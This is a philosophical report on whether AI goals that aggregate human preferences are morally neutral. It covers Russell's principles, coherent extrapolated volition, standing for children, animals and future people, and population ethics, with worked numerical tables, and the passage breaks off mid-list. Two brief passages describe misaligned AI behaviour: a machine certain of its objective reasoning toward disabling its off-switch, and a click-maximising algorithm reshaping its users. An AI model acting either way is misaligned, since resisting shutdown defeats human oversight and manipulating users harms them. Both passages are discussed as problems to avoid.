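# Moral assumptions inside the goal of satisfying aggregate human preferences

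## The proposal that an AI should satisfy everyone's preferences

AI alignment is the field that tries to get AI systems to act as people want them to. Half of the work is the technical problem of giving a machine a goal and making sure it pursues only that goal. The other half is choosing the goal. This choice matters more as the systems grow more capable, because a machine able to steer an economy would affect billions of people who disagree about how to live. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asked whether anyone can align such a machine without some people imposing their views on the rest.

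One proposal is that an AI should satisfy the combined preferences of humanity as far as it can. This report calls any objective of this form an aggregate-preference goal. The proposal is attractive because it seems that nobody would have to write a moral theory into the AI. Engineers would not need to decide whether liberty matters more than piety, or whether a quiet life is better than an ambitious one. The AI would find out what people want and get them as much of it as possible.

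*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against the proposal, listing it among four linked assumptions and finding two or more of the four in most approaches to alignment. The proposal's two best-known forms come from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

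### Russell's three principles

In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell criticises his own field's "standard model" of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine optimises it. He argues that this works for chess, but that in the wider world people will almost certainly get the objective wrong, and a capable machine will pursue it anyway and resist interference. His example is a social media algorithm designed to maximise clicks, which learns to change its users so that their clicks are easier to predict.

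His replacement, which he sets out in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, has three principles:

1. The machine has one objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, it does not know what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate evidence about them is what people do.

The uncertainty in principle 2 does most of the safety work. Suppose a machine is considering an action that is equally likely, for all it can tell, to be worth +2 or −1 to the person it serves. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, and the person lets it go ahead in the good case and switches it off in the bad one, the average is half of 2 plus half of 0, which is 1. So a machine that is unsure of the objective has a reason to leave its off-switch alone, where a machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to disable it. (The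 argument needs a person who can tell the good case from the bad one. Later versions of the model allow for people who choose imperfectly.)

Principle 3 is complicated by the fact that people act differently when a machine is learning from them. Russell's lecture slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, give a toy example in which a person does better by choosing in a way that teaches a robot their preferences. The person values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents, but the robot does not know this. It watches the person choose two staples, two paperclips or one of each, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Two staples are worth the most on their own, at $1.02, but a robot that sees this choice infers that the person prefers staples and makes 90 of them, for a total of $46.92. If the person takes one of each, worth $1.00, the robot infers that the person has little preference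 between them and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00.

Both cases involve exactly one person, so neither shows what to do when two people want different things. The machine's uncertainty does not help with that, because even a machine that knew everyone's preferences perfectly would need a way to trade them off. Russell lists "social aggregation" as an unsolved problem, along with evil individuals, the comparison of preferences between people, and preferences that change over time. But he already treats "human preferences" as one thing to maximise in the first principle, and for more than one human that phrase has no definite meaning until someone supplies a rule for combining their preferences.

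### The exchange in Noema

*The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, an April 2024 essay in Noema by its editor, Nathan Gardels, argued that talk of aligning AI with human values runs into the old problem that no single conception of the good life suits all times and peoples. Russell wrote to Gardels that this was a straw man, and Gardels published the reply in *Human-Compatible AI*.

Critics keep asking Russell whose values he is going to put in the machine, and he thinks they are confusing two meanings of the word. In ordinary speech, values are what a person uses to settle moral dilemmas. In economics and AI, "value" means something close to utility, a measure of how desirable anything is, including pizza. Russell means the technical sense, and he prefers to talk about preferences because the word "seems to steer clear of judgmental preconceptions about morality". The machine would learn a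 separate predictive model for each person on Earth. He considers these billions of models a modest demand, given that Facebook already kept more than two billion profiles. Moral dilemmas worry him much less. He writes that a machine could get most of them wrong without catastrophe, and that the survival of the human race is not one of them.

He then takes up the diversity of values. An AI that adds up the utilities of everyone alive and maximises the total, he says, "necessarily implements exactly the plurality of values you describe". If an action affects only Chinese people, the AI's choice will reflect their supposed communitarian values, and if it affects only Americans, their supposed individualism. If an action affects both groups and they disagree, there will have to be trade-offs, whether the choice is made by an AI, the United Nations, Microsoft or God.

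A few lines later, Russell makes a different sort of claim. If someone holds a religious belief that requires killing you, he says, "your right to life trumps their deeply held religious belief every time", and this limits how much weight such beliefs can have.

Most readers will agree with Russell about the killing, but adding up preferences does not guarantee his conclusion. If the victim's loss counts for 1,000 and each believer's satisfaction counts for 1, the total favours the killing once there are 1,001 believers. Perhaps Russell meant only that a life will outweigh a belief with any realistic numbers, and that may well be true. But "every time" is a stronger claim, and a limit on how much a belief can weigh is a rule that someone adds to the sum on moral grounds. His slides contain another such rule, the advice to "zero out" sadism and envy. The point about the UN and Microsoft has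 the same difficulty. Every decision-maker does face trade-offs, so someone has to choose how the machine will make them.

Russell's main concern is to stop machines from causing disaster by pursuing a badly specified goal, and nothing above counts against that. He never explicitly claims that summing utilities is morally neutral. But he offers it as an answer to people who ask whose values go into the machine, and that answer works only if the summing introduces no contested values of its own.

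### Coherent extrapolated volition

The other well-known version, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV, 2004), is older and more ambitious. It proposes that an AI act on what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they would like to be, and had gone on growing up together. "Volition" means the wish behind a choice. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then his volition is box B. "Extrapolated" means that the AI works out such corrections for a person's whole outlook, including the parts the person would rather be without. "Coherent" means that it acts where the corrected wishes of many people agree. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one of 10%. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent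 extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives an example. Nearly everyone, on reflection, would want no AI to turn them into paperclips, so the AI prevents that, but people would go on disagreeing about pizza toppings, so it leaves toppings alone. Yudkowsky's motive was a kind of fairness. He wrote that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else", and CEV was his way of leaving the choice to humanity. He granted that the programmers must still choose the starting definition of volition.

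### Preferences, utilities and a small example

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. Ann prefers tea to coffee if she would rather have tea when nothing else is at stake. Researchers often try to infer preferences from behaviour, but Gabriel points out that the preferences people reveal through their behaviour can differ from what they would want with better information and from what is good for them.

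A utility function is a set of numbers that represents one individual's preferences over options, with higher numbers for options the individual likes better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the mathematical results behind this idea. In the most famous of these, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences obey certain axioms of consistency, then a utility function exists that represents them. The numbers represent preferences over gambles as well as the ranking of options. If Ann's utility function gives option A a 1, option B a 0.4 and option C a 0, then she is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C.

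The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Multiplying all of Ann's numbers by ten gives 10, 4 and 0, and doubling them and adding one gives 3, 1.8 and 1. Both sets describe her choices as well as the original numbers do.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a single number can represent values that a person has never weighed against each other. They also note that the theory assumes a complete ranking, which people often lack. The example below assumes that people do have complete rankings and that single numbers can represent their values, so any remaining problem with the aggregate-preference goal must have a different source.

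Aggregation turns many people's preferences into one ranking or choice. In an invented example, an AI has to bring about one of three options, and three people care which one it chooses.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Cal | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

C's column has the highest total, so the AI picks C. Ben and Cal get their favourite, and Ann gets the option she likes least.

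### Three senses of "neutral"

Whether the AI has stayed morally neutral in picking C depends on what neutrality means. Roughly, a goal is neutral if someone can state it and carry it out without taking sides on a disputed moral question. Political philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether governments can be neutral, and they have found that people mean several things by the word. Patten's 2012 article *Liberal Neutrality* distinguishes between the intention behind a policy, the policy itself, and its effects. A similar division works for the goals of an AI.

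Neutrality in content means that the goal favours no view of the good life. An aggregate-preference goal seems to pass this test because it doesn't mention God, freedom or family, but the test is easy to pass. Patten imagines legislators who establish the majority's church because they expect the link to make the state look more legitimate, with no opinion on whether the church's teaching is true. Their reasons involve no judgement about the good life, but most people would still say that the state is favouring that church.

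Procedural neutrality means treating everyone the same way. Yudkowsky wanted this when he refused to give programmers a larger vote, and a sum with one term per person seems to provide it. Patten gives the example of a local authority that opens a public field to any group that signs up, whatever its sport. Many people want to play softball and only a few want to play cricket, so the cricketers never find enough players for a proper match. Patten still considers the policy neutral because everyone has an equal right to the field. Ann is in the cricketers' position because she lost even though her numbers went into the total in the same way as everyone else's.

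Equal treatment requires a unit of measurement. Patten compares a philanthropist who gives two projects the same amount of money with one who gives each project whatever will bring both to the same level of success. "The same amount" has a clear meaning there because money is measured in dollars. It is much less clear what it would mean to give two people's preferences the same amount of attention. An AI could give each person one vote, give each person a scale of the same length, or weight each preference by how intensely the person feels it. Each method treats people alike in some respect, and they can recommend different actions. Much of the dispute over the aggregate-preference goal is about whether one of these methods is free of moral assumptions.

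Neutrality in effect means that no view fares worse than any other. Hardly anything meets this standard. Patten notes that even basic liberties make it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to flourish than it would be in a society that locked people into them. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that John Rawls thought neutrality of this kind "undoubtedly impossible". No outcome in the table is neutral in effect, since A is the worst for Ben and Cal, C is the worst for Ann, and B leaves Ann further from her favourite than it leaves the other two from theirs. But this is a weak objection to the aggregate-preference goal, because every rival goal fails the same test. Inaction fails it too, since it tends to favour whichever side is already stronger, as Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*.

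Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality as a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways for an AI system to approximate it, such as declining to answer or setting out every reasonable view. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines a neutral AI by maximum equal approval, with the aim of creating an information source that everyone trusts. Both approaches are sensible for a chatbot answering a question about police budgets, but they work poorly for an AI that has to bring about A, B or C, because it cannot present all three and let the reader decide.

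Patten offers more help to a defender of the aggregate-preference goal. He thinks that neutrality is "downstream" of other values. A country may stay neutral between two neighbours for a partisan reason, such as keeping a third as a friend. Likewise, a state may be neutral between ways of life because it holds the moral view that people should have a fair opportunity to direct their own lives. That view also limits the neutrality it supports, since the state owes nothing to a conception of the good that would deny other people the same opportunity. On this reading, Russell's ruling on the murderous believer no longer looks like a mistake. A value such as self-determination or the right to life is the reason for the machine to treat most preferences even-handedly, and also the reason to exclude preferences that would violate that value.

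This may be the best way to understand the whole proposal, but it gives up the original selling point that nobody had to put moral values into the machine. Somebody has now put one in, and defending the machine means arguing that this value is a good one.

### The claim at issue

The following sections examine the claim that no version of the aggregate-preference goal is neutral, even in content and procedure. Every version requires decisions about who counts, which of their preferences count, how to compare the strength of different people's preferences, and how to combine them all. People disagree on moral grounds about each of these decisions. Seth Baum made a related argument in 2020, based on three decisions rather than four.

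The table of Ann, Ben and Cal already depends on all four decisions. It includes only three people. It uses their ratings as given, with no check for ignorance, resignation or spite. It sets each person's lowest rating at 0 and highest at 1, then adds the ratings with equal weight. Each later section changes one decision and recomputes the result to show how easily the winner changes. This matters because if C won whichever way the decisions were made, the moral assumptions would still exist but would not affect the outcome.

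## Which living beings are counted

An AI that aims to satisfy everyone's preferences needs a definition of "everyone". In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) borrows the legal term "standing", which people have in court if the law lets them bring a case. Under the aggregate-preference goal, individuals have standing if their own preferences go directly into the total.

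Having standing is different from being cared about by someone who has it. If Ann loves her dog, she gives higher numbers to outcomes in which the dog is comfortable, so the AI will make some effort to keep it comfortable. But the dog's comfort counts only as much as Ann cares about it, and not at all if she stops caring. A dog with standing would have its own row in the table, so its preferences would count whether or not Ann cared about them.

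In the example of Ann, Ben and Cal, the winning option depends on who is on the list. With all three on it, C wins by 2.0 to 1.7. Without Cal, the totals are 1.0 for A, 1.1 for B and 1.0 for C, so B wins. If the AI serves only Ann, A wins. In all three cases, each person's preferences are the same and the AI adds them up the same way.

### Users, children and people judged dangerous

The narrowest group a designer is likely to count is the AI's own users. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns from its occupants how to drive. Driving fast saves them time, but driving slowly saves energy, which is better for almost everyone else. He cites a study in which cars' energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how engineers had programmed them, which would be an enormous difference across all the world's cars. A car that learns only from its occupants denies standing to everyone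 who breathes the air outside. Microsoft had a different problem with its chatbot Tay. Letting Tay learn from the Twitter users who talked to it gave standing to a group Microsoft would never have picked, and they soon taught it obscenities.

Counting all living humans avoids both problems, but it includes many people too young to vote in any country. When Baum wrote, about a quarter of the world's population was under 15. Elections exclude children because they are thought to lack the judgement to choose a government. That is a weaker reason to exclude them here, because a six-year-old can have preferences without political judgement. Baum thinks leaving children out may not do much harm as long as their parents have standing, since parents invest heavily in their children. But he also points out that the young tend to differ from their elders on some questions, such as the acceptance of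 gay and transgender people, so parents would be imperfect stand-ins.

Infants are a harder case. Yudkowsky worried that a machine extrapolating a baby's wishes in isolation might find no wish to become an ordinary adult, because that idea belongs to the parents and isn't in the baby's mind at six months. He thought it would be a mistake to divert babies from growing up based on a philosophical theory. This was one of his reasons for having the machine act on humanity's combined wishes rather than on each person's separately.

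People whom others consider dangerous might also be excluded. Baum asks whether serial killers should have a say in how an AI behaves, and notes that some democracies take the vote away from convicted felons. But someone has to define who is dangerous, and ideas about madness and mental illness have changed dramatically over time.

Arbital discusses a worse case, in which 90% of humanity would, even after ideal reflection, be content with a world where they can create artificial people and hurt them. Its suggested safeguard is to let the extrapolated versions of the project's contributors approve or reject the result for humanity as a whole. If they reject it, the AI runs the process again without the parts of people's extrapolated selves that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. This is defended as a kind of poetic justice, since anyone who thinks it is fine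 to act unilaterally is in no position to complain when others do it to them. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on a moral claim about what people forfeit by their attitude to others, and the safeguard gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has. In 2004 Yudkowsky disliked the similar idea of weighting people by their wisdom and kindness, because "it smacks of disenfranchisement".

### Why the group cannot vote on its own membership

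People cannot vote on who counts until somebody has chosen the voters. Philosophers call this the boundary problem. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius (2004) observes that every notion of democracy refers to "a people" who govern themselves, and that the classic works on democracy contain surprisingly little about who belongs to it. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* quotes the political theorist F. G. Whelan, who concluded in 1983 that democratic theory cannot settle disputes about the boundary, because a democratic method presupposes a group that can use it.

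Suppose Ann and Ben vote on whether to give Cal standing, and each cares only about the result. Admitting Cal changes the winner from B to C. Ann would drop from 0.4 to 0 and Ben would rise from 0.7 to 1, so Ann votes against, Ben votes in favor, and the vote is tied. If Cal also votes, Cal is admitted by two votes to one. The outcome therefore depends on whether Cal already has the standing they are voting on.

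For the same reason, Baum argues that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out". An AI can run a process that revises its own membership, but someone has to choose the first members. He compares this with women's suffrage in countries such as the United States, where women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Similarly, in Yudkowsky's plan, the programmers start with the humans alive today, and the majority's extrapolated wishes then determine whether to "extend citizenship to chimpanzees". He acknowledged that the process could also exclude people, and that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%.

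Arrhenius's own solution is the all-affected principle, described in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Who Decides who Gets to Decide?*, which holds that people affected by a decision should have power over it. His example is the referendum on Stockholm's congestion tax, in which only residents of the city could vote, although the tax may have mattered most to people living just outside. The principle applies without a vote, so it avoids the circle of voting on who may vote. Arrhenius therefore thinks Whelan's conclusion is too radical, since a theory of democracy can state an ideal that includes who should take part. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* he adds that a decision made by a democratic method is democratic only if the right group made it.

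One difficulty is that who is affected may depend on what the group decides. For example, the route of a new motorway determines which village it runs through. The political philosopher Robert Goodin concluded from this that everyone whom a decision could affect should have a say. This is startling for most decisions, because it gives votes to a vast number of distant people. It is much less startling for an AI able to steer the world economy, and it supports the usual choice of counting all of humanity.

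The all-affected principle supports counting animals as well as humans, since farming policy affects a caged hen more than it affects almost any voter. Limiting the principle to beings who can take part in politics would exclude infants along with hens. Even when limited to humans, it is a moral principle that people reject for moral reasons. A patriot, for example, may think that a national government's AI should serve that country's citizens first, however much it affects foreigners. The all-affected principle may well be the best answer to the boundary problem, but a designer who adopts it is making a contested moral choice.

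### The argument for counting animals

Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues that it is wrong to stop at humans. His alternative, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, extrapolates the wishes of all sentient beings rather than only those of humans. A being is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad to it. The proposal also covers beings who do not exist yet, but the argument about animals alive today is separable, and it goes roughly as follows:

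1. If there is a non-negligible chance that a being is sentient, then its interests matter morally.
2. There is at least such a chance for nearly all animals, and the evidence is strong for vertebrates and many invertebrates.
3. The AI will look after beings without standing only to the extent that those with standing care about them.
4. There is a real chance that humans would not care enough about animals, even after ideal reflection.
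5. We would refuse to run this risk with a group of humans, and no relevant difference makes it acceptable with animals.

So designers who are able to give animals standing have a strong moral reason to do it.

Moret supports the last two premises with an analogy to a version of CEV that extrapolates only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive whose company builds the AI. After enough reflection, men might give women's interests the same importance as their own, but hardly anyone would accept the plan on that basis, because men also might not. We would trust the men-only version even less if men had spent their history treating everyone else as humans treat farm animals, keeping them in misery and killing most of them before adulthood. Humans do have that record with animals, and Moret adds that people tend to care more about those who are close and similar to them.

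The analogy is persuasive about the risk, but the conclusion does not follow from the first premise alone, because a being's interests can matter morally without its wishes helping to direct a superintelligence. A designer could protect hens by adding a rule against cages, without including any hen's preferences in the aggregate. Moret's argument does not show that this would be worse for the hens than including them. However, such a rule is the kind of moral content that the aggregate-preference goal was supposed to make unnecessary.

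The first premise also covers a great many beings. When Moret's paper appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI*, a reader objected that sentience has no clear lower limit and asked how much an ant would count for. A few years earlier, Baum had described the research on sentience in fish as inconclusive and noted some evidence of it in crayfish. A test for which beings count does not determine how much weight each one gets, and with animals that weight can decide the outcome.

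Suppose the three options also affect a hen. She does well under B and badly under A and C, so she rates B at 1 and the other two at 0.

| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben and Cal only | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | C |
| With the hen at weight 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | C |
| With the hen at weight 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | B and C tie |
| With the hen at weight 1 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | B |

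B scores higher than C once the hen's weight exceeds 0.3. With 31 hens that have the same ratings, a weight of 0.01 each is enough. So the hens' ratings can determine the outcome even if each hen counts for a hundredth as much as a person. Many people will see this as a reason not to count hens, but Moret would presumably worry about what happens to the 31 hens under C.

### Whether human concern is enough

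The most natural reply is that animals don't need to be counted directly because humans care about them. Moret attributes a version of this reply to Russell, who holds that human preferences already include the welfare of animals and an AI would act on those preferences with more foresight than people do. CEV's defenders can add that if animals deserve better treatment, people who knew more and had thought longer would want them to have it.

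Suppose the hen in the example has no row, but Ann reads about battery cages and begins to care. Her rating of B must rise from 0.4 to more than 0.7 before B beats C. If it rises only to 0.6, C still wins by 2.0 to 1.9, even though Ann's concern is real and the AI has counted all of it.

Factory farming is the obvious test of the reply, and it seriously weakens the version in which the AI learns what people want from their behavior. People keep buying factory-farmed products, so an AI learning from this would conclude that most of them care somewhat less about the animals than about the price. Baum points out that robots already manage livestock in some places. If these robots learn their values only from humans, they could continue the mistreatment. They could even make it worse if they replace farmhands who have some empathy with the animals and learn their values from the farm's management.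 If the robots also learned from the animals, they might find ways to treat them better without producing less meat, or they might conclude that the animals should go free.

The test is less decisive against CEV, which is meant to correct for ignorance and thoughtlessness. People may tolerate factory farms because they have never looked inside one, or they may know enough and prefer cheap chicken. Moret doesn't claim to know which, but he treats the farms as evidence that relying on human concern is risky, and that seems right. Arbital argues, however, that once a superintelligence exists, most people would gain very little from hurting animals, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. This is quite plausible for eggs, because if the AI can make a perfect egg without a hen, Ben and Cal lose nothing by giving way to Ann.

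Human concern for animals is less likely to protect them when their suffering is part of something people value for its own sake. Someone who loves a wild forest usually wants the foxes to go on eating the rabbits. No substitute will satisfy that person, and few people would argue on the rabbits' behalf. Human concern is likely to protect animals when people have to give up little to do so, but there is no guarantee that this will be the case.

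Moret reports a second argument from Russell, that it would be hard to justify building a machine that cares more about animals than humans do. This is probably right as a prediction about what people will agree to build. But the argument assumes that only human wishes can justify what the machine does, and anyone who wants animals counted in their own right rejects that assumption.

Arbital gives two further reasons for leaving animals out. First, designers might be wrong to think that animals matter. Human reflection would catch that mistake, but giving animals standing could make it permanent. Second, the extrapolated wishes of animals might be horrifying. Animals might, for instance, outvote humans and choose to become god-emperors ruling over other, suffering animals. Moret replies that the victims would have standing too, and that the wish to escape intense suffering is probably the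 strongest any sentient being can have.

Arbital concedes that these two reasons would also justify the designers in extrapolating only their own wishes. The designers might be wrong to think that the rest of humanity should have a say, and their own reflection would catch the mistake. Other people's extrapolated wishes might also contain something horrifying. So the case for including all humans and no animals has to rest on something else.

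### Standing for those whose cooperation is needed

Arbital's remaining argument treats standing as part of a bargain. CEV is supposed to prevent a fight over who controls the world, and it can do that only if the people capable of starting one accept it. Animals are not funding the project or choosing to tolerate it, and they will not rise up if it ignores them. "Everyone alive gets an equal say" is a Schelling point, an option that people can converge on without negotiating because it stands out. On this view, a vegan has no grounds for complaint, because she has the same share of influence as everyone else and can use some of it to help animals. It would be unfair to build her views about animals into the AI in advance when nobody else gets that privilege.

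Factory farming is no objection to this argument, because it includes no guarantee that animals would do well. The argument also has practical force, since Moret accepts that people who strongly prefer ordinary CEV might react so badly to his version that animals would end up worse off than if nobody had proposed it. He also worries that a machine meant to value certain beings could misjudge their suffering and accidentally do more harm than one with a less ambitious goal. He therefore leaves open whether anyone should try to build what he describes.

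However, the bargain doesn't easily explain why powerless humans deserve standing. Toddlers and uncontacted tribes cannot threaten anybody's AI project, but CEV includes them. Arbital's reasons are that leaving them out would be "jerkish", that they will live in the future the AI shapes, that their relatives might take offence, and that including them keeps the boundary simple. The first is a moral reason, and it also applies to a hen if she can suffer. Many animals will live in that future too, and some people would certainly take offence if animals were left out. Only simplicity clearly favours a line around the human species, but many other boundaries would also be simple, including one around only the AI project's chief executive.

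A commenter on the Arbital page argues that if the bargain is meant to avoid conflict, the natural rule is to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to break it. Equal shares would give powerful people such an incentive, since almost every researcher, investor and regulator would lose much of their current influence. The commenter lists other rules people could argue for, such as weighting everyone by their present power or counting every creature the AI can extrapolate, but doubts that any stands out enough to end the argument.

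Bargaining alone would not give each living human an equal share. It would give the powerful more and the powerless nothing. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) counts every living human equally, which requires the further belief that humans are owed equal consideration whatever their power. Most people hold that belief, and it is a good one. But designers who use it to include toddlers can't exclude hens just because hens have nothing to bargain with. They need a reason why species matters, and people have disagreed about such reasons on moral grounds for centuries.

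### How an AI would learn what a hen prefers

A designer who wants to count hens' preferences has to infer them, because hens can't report them. Baum suggests that an AI could watch how animals behave or scan their brains, but he thinks that interpreting the results would be a major challenge. Humans do not know what it is like to be a cow or a frog, so the programmers would have to make sweeping assumptions about what a given movement or brain signal means. If an observer offers a hen two pens, the one she walks into is some evidence of which she prefers. It is much weaker evidence of how she would rank three economic policies whose effects will reach her in a year's time.

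In Moret's version, the AI also has to work out what the hen would want if she knew more and could think about it. He argues that if an AI can model a human mind in enough detail to do this, it can probably do it for simpler minds. He admits that we have no idea what the extrapolated preferences of a squirrel would look like, though he does not think this is a reason to exclude squirrels. But the more reasoning power the AI adds to its model of a squirrel, the harder it is to tell whether the resulting wishes come from the squirrel or from the additions.

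The alternative is a proxy, someone who states a preference on behalf of a being who can't. Baum compares this to voting systems in which an absent member gives their vote to a trusted associate. He thinks a proxy may be the only option for plants, rivers and other things with no minds to examine. Unlike an absent member, a hen can't choose her own proxy, so the designer has to choose for her, and the candidates might include a farmer, a vet and an animal-rights campaigner.

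In the example, the campaigner might have chosen the hen's ratings of 0, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. The farmer might agree that B is best for the hen and A is worst, but rate C at 0.8, thinking that she would do nearly as well there with food, warmth and no foxes. With the hen at full weight, B wins by 2.7 to 2.0 on the campaigner's ratings, but C wins by 2.8 to 2.7 on the farmer's.

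## Future people and digital minds

People who have not been born have no preferences for an AI to find, whereas a hen already has preferences, even though she is hard to question. Some future people will exist only if the AI acts one way rather than another, and what they want will depend partly on the world it has made. A powerful AI that tries to satisfy everyone's preferences therefore also determines whose preferences there will be, through ordinary decisions about housing or medicine.

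Baum describes a case in which the AI's initial choice of whose preferences count tends to reinforce itself. He cites a poll in which most Americans opposed a range of human enhancement technologies. If only humans have standing, an AI might respect that view, and no enhanced "posthumans" would ever exist to object to being left out. If posthumans also have standing, their wish to exist counts against the human wish to stay human, and they might well come into being.

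Future people could vastly outnumber everyone alive today, since Earth should stay habitable for a few billion years. If they have no standing, their interests count only as far as present people care about them. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that measured how much less a gain or loss matters to people for each year it is delayed. The resulting discount rates ran from −6% a year, which makes later gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes them worth nothing. At 5%, saving 100 lives a century from now counts for less than saving one today. Baum attributes much of the spread to differences in the researchers' methods, so the weight an AI gives the future could depend on how its designers chose to measure people's concern for it.

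### Three ways to count people who might not exist

Suppose two more people, Dee and Eli, are born only if the AI picks A, and each would rate their life at 0.8. The AI could count only the people who exist whichever option it picks, maximise the total for everyone who ends up existing, or maximise their average.

| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total for Ann, Ben and Cal only | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | C |
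| Total for everyone who exists | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 | A |
| Average for everyone who exists | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.67 | C |

The first row expresses the person-affecting view. It is appealing because if the AI picks C, Dee and Eli never exist and so lose nothing. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the view by saying that morality is "about making people happy, not making happy people". But *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that a strict version gives us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change, and may give us a reason not to if protecting them requires sacrifices from us. Any large policy also changes who meets whom, and so which children are born. Almost everyone living a century from now would owe their existence to what a powerful AI chose, so this view comes close to counting only people alive today.

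The rule also gives no weight to misery. If Dee and Eli were born under C instead, into constant agony, the first row would be the same and the AI would still pick C. Some philosophers avoid this by holding that it is wrong to create a bad life, but that there is no reason to create a good one just because it would be good. Baum mentions the philosopher David Benatar, who takes this asymmetry to an extreme. Benatar holds that having children can be bad but cannot be good, and concludes that humanity should die out.

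Designers may adopt a person-affecting view without noticing. Peter Eckersley warns in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that methods for learning an objective from people may already commit an AI to such a view, because they combine the preferences of people who exist. Russell's principle that a machine's evidence about human preferences comes from human behavior seems open to the same worry, since people not yet born have no behavior to observe.

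Maximising the total gives Dee and Eli full weight, but it leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. A thousand people with excellent lives, at 0.9 each, have a total of 900. A hundred thousand people with lives barely worth living, at 0.01 each, have a total of 1,000, so the second population counts as better. A large enough second population would have the higher total however good the lives in the first were.

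Maximising the average avoids this, because adding lives at 0.01 lowers the average, but it leads to the sadistic conclusion. If 100 people are at 0.9, adding 100 fairly happy people at 0.7 lowers the average to 0.8, while adding one tortured person at −5 (negative numbers represent lives worse than nothing) lowers it only to about 0.84. An AI maximising the average would therefore choose to add the tortured person. The average also rises when people below it disappear. C scores 0.67 with Ann alive and 1.0 if she dies first.

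### The point at which a life adds nothing

For a fixed list of people, the starting point of the ratings doesn't affect how the options rank. If every rating that Ann, Ben and Cal give is lowered by 0.5, each option's total falls by 1.5, so C still wins. Averages also keep their order, since each falls by 0.5. But when the number of people varies, the ranking by total can depend on the starting point. With Dee and Eli included, lowering every rating by 0.5 reduces A's total by 2.5 and the other two by 1.5. A drops to 0.1, B to 0.2 and C to 0.5, so the winner changes from A to C.

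So an AI that maximises the total needs a true zero, the level at which an extra life neither adds to the total nor takes from it. If that level is below 0.3 on the table's scale, creating Dee and Eli raises the total and the AI chooses A, but if it is above 0.3, the AI chooses C.

Preference data do not show where the zero is. Dee's choices could show which of two jobs she prefers, but she never chooses between her life and never having lived. An AI could ask whether she is glad to have been born, and her answer would be some evidence, but a designer would still have to decide how much gladness corresponds to zero. Even her 0.8 assumes that the zero has already been set. Ann's scale runs from her worst option to her best, but Dee exists under only one option, so the ends of her scale can't be set the same way.

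Philosophers have not agreed on the zero point for welfare either. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* notes that the literature contains several rival definitions of a neutral life, and that the test for whether a life is neutral can vary with the theory of welfare. A designer has to pick one definition, and in the example that choice determines who is born.

### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

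There are severe limits to how far any formula can keep the good features of the total and the average without the bad ones. Gustaf Arrhenius, who also wrote on the boundary problem, proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000) that any ranking of populations by their members' welfare that meets three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three counter-intuitive conclusions.

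In plain words, the conditions are these:

- If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, the first is better.
- If it is bad to add a group of people who are worse off than those already there, it is at least as bad to add a larger group who are worse off still.
- Enough excellent lives can make up for a small loss to one person.

Two of the three conclusions are the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion. The third is that a population whose members are all equally happy can be worse than a less equal population of the same size with lower total and average happiness.

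Eckersley reproduces a simpler theorem, from an unpublished book by Arrhenius, that is short enough to follow with invented numbers. A value of zero means a life that adds nothing.

| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| P | 1,000 people at 0.9 |
| Q | The same 1,000 people at 0.95, plus 1,000,000 others at 0.01 |
| R | All 1,001,000 people at 0.02 |
| S | All 1,001,000 people at 0.03 |

1. Q is no worse than P, because the original thousand gain and the extra lives are worth living.
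2. R is at least as good as Q, because it is perfectly equal and has a higher total and average.
3. S is better than R, because everyone is better off.
4. P is at least as good as S, because no number of lives barely worth living can outweigh a thousand excellent ones.

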